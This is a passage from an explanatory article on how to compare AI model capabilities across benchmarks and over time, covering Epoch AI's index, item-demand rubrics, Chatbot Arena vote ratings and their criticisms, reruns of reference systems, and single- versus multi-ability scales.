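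The statistical model can't produce scores of 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It could do so because, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but 99% corresponds to only 22 points above.

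A shared scale also needs enough links between the results. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its values are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal and external data, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*.

### Rating what each item demands

An ability estimated by these methods depends on which other systems and tests are in the data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating the items directly. It uses rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other minds. Level 0 means an item doesn't require the ability, and the top level is "5 or more".

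GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings of a sample of items had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people had agreed on.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the evaluator takes the items that demand no higher level on any other scale, calculates the success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The ability is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of those items right. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would push that average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

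This makes the scales attractive for comparisons over time. An old model's measured ability does not change when better models or harder benchmarks appear, and the two tests do not need to share any items or systems.

A profile of abilities can also help predict whether a model will succeed on an item. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect the model to fail because the item demands more than its ability on the second scale. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 language models. Each program took an item's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimated the model's chance of success.

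They compared these programs with others that worked from the text of the items, including fine-tuned language models. On familiar kinds of items, the programs that used ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best of the others and gave considerably more accurate probabilities. On new tasks and benchmarks, they predicted results substantially better than the best alternative. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over from one test to another.

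Still, the levels come from people's ideas of what makes a question hard, and other things may be hard for a machine. NIST's summary reports that on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for the 22 models. Changing the rater could also shift the scale, so an evaluator who replaces GPT-4o should first have the new model rate some of the old items, which in effect serve as anchors for the rater.

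### Ratings from votes

On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A rating formula of the Elo type turns the votes into a scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes. The expected share of votes follows the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of the item. The scale has no ceiling, because a better model can always beat the current best. But the ratings depend on who votes and what they ask. Comparing models across years also requires older models that are still taking part, or a chain of opponents linking the old models to the new ones.

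*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the Arena for letting a few companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

The operators replied that any developer could submit more models for testing, and that they publish scores only for models that developers release. The second rule stops a company from advertising the score of one version while selling another. But the bias remains if the company uses private ratings to choose which version to release and the votes behind those ratings also count towards its public rating. Counting only votes cast after the company has chosen would remove the bias.

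The other main criticism is that developers have unequal access to the Arena's data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. It also reports that training on even limited additional Arena data can produce a relative gain of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, which would raise a score of 20% to about 42%. This suggests that unequal access gives some developers an advantage, but it doesn't establish how much any company's Arena rating rose, because ArenaHard is a separate test.

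Votes can't simply replace missing benchmark scores. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark rankings with preference rankings, using published results from thousands of open models. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ordinary benchmark ranking correlated only 0.04 to 0.20 with rankings by helpfulness or honesty. Giving more weight to the questions that best predicted the preferences raised the correlations to between 0.33 and 0.71. The preferences came from programs that predict people's ratings, so the exact figures may not hold for real voters.

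### Running the old systems again

The most direct way to link two editions of a test is to run an old system on the new edition. Suppose a reference system scored 60% on the old edition and scores 40% on the new one. The new edition is then about 0.81 logits harder. If a new system scores 70% on the new edition, we would expect it to score about 84% on the old one.

One reference system is not enough, because it may have trained on the old items or be unusually weak on the new kind of question. With four or five, the evaluator can check whether their scores all show a similar difference in difficulty between the old and new tests. As the tests get harder, the evaluator needs to add stronger reference systems while the previous ones still give useful scores.

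Reference systems are also useful when the items stay the same but the setup changes. Many models' scores jumped after Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Evaluators can run a few old models in both setups to see how much of a later rise comes from the upgrade.

To answer questions about training, researchers need to know how the reference systems were trained. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) released six one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different public collection of text. They removed test passages from the training text and kept the other training settings the same. A researcher with another collection can train a model the same way and attribute a difference in results to the text.

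### Whether one number is enough

Epoch AI's index, vote ratings and the usual form of item response theory all give each system a single number. This works surprisingly well for language models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions from Ho and colleagues' single number had an average R² of 0.81.

However, the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The single number leaves out these differences, which someone choosing a model for programming would want to know.

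*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tested the single-ability assumption more directly by adding people to the data. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank the two kinds of test by difficulty for both groups. The study replaced the single ability with four, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

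The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the single number did. Some of that advantage probably comes from including people, so four abilities may help less when comparing only models. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits settled on the same four abilities only after the researchers added strong assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists and that new releases tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently from the other six.

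An evaluator can check whether the assumption holds for a particular purpose by comparing predicted scores with actual ones, without fitting four abilities. Suppose models X and Y both have an index of 150, and a coding benchmark and an image benchmark both have a difficulty of 150. The formula predicts that each model will score 50% on each benchmark. If X scores 70% on coding and 30% on images, and Y the reverse, every prediction is off by 20 percentage points, even though the average is correct. The evaluator should then report coding and images separately, as Epoch AI does with its indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

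The right method depends mainly on what the evaluator wants to compare and which data exist:

| Comparison | Suitable method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two editions of one test | Item response theory with anchors | Results for each item, and secret anchors | Leaked anchors look like progress |
| Models on questions like those in a benchmark | Mixed model | Results for each question, preferably from repeated runs | Margins of error that rest on wrong assumptions |
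| Many models over several years, with only total scores | Index of whole benchmarks | Models that took several benchmarks | Sparse links, and values that change with each refit |
| A known model on a new kind of task | Demand scales | A rubric and a consistent rater | Tasks that are hard for machines in ways the rubric omits |
| Which of two assistants people prefer | Head-to-head votes | Enough votes from people like the intended users | Private selection and unequal access to data |
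| Scores from before and after a change of items or setup | Reruns of reference systems | Several old systems that can still run | Old systems that score near zero or have seen the items |
| Systems with different strengths | A separate scale for each ability | Several benchmarks for each ability | Too few results to tell the abilities apart |
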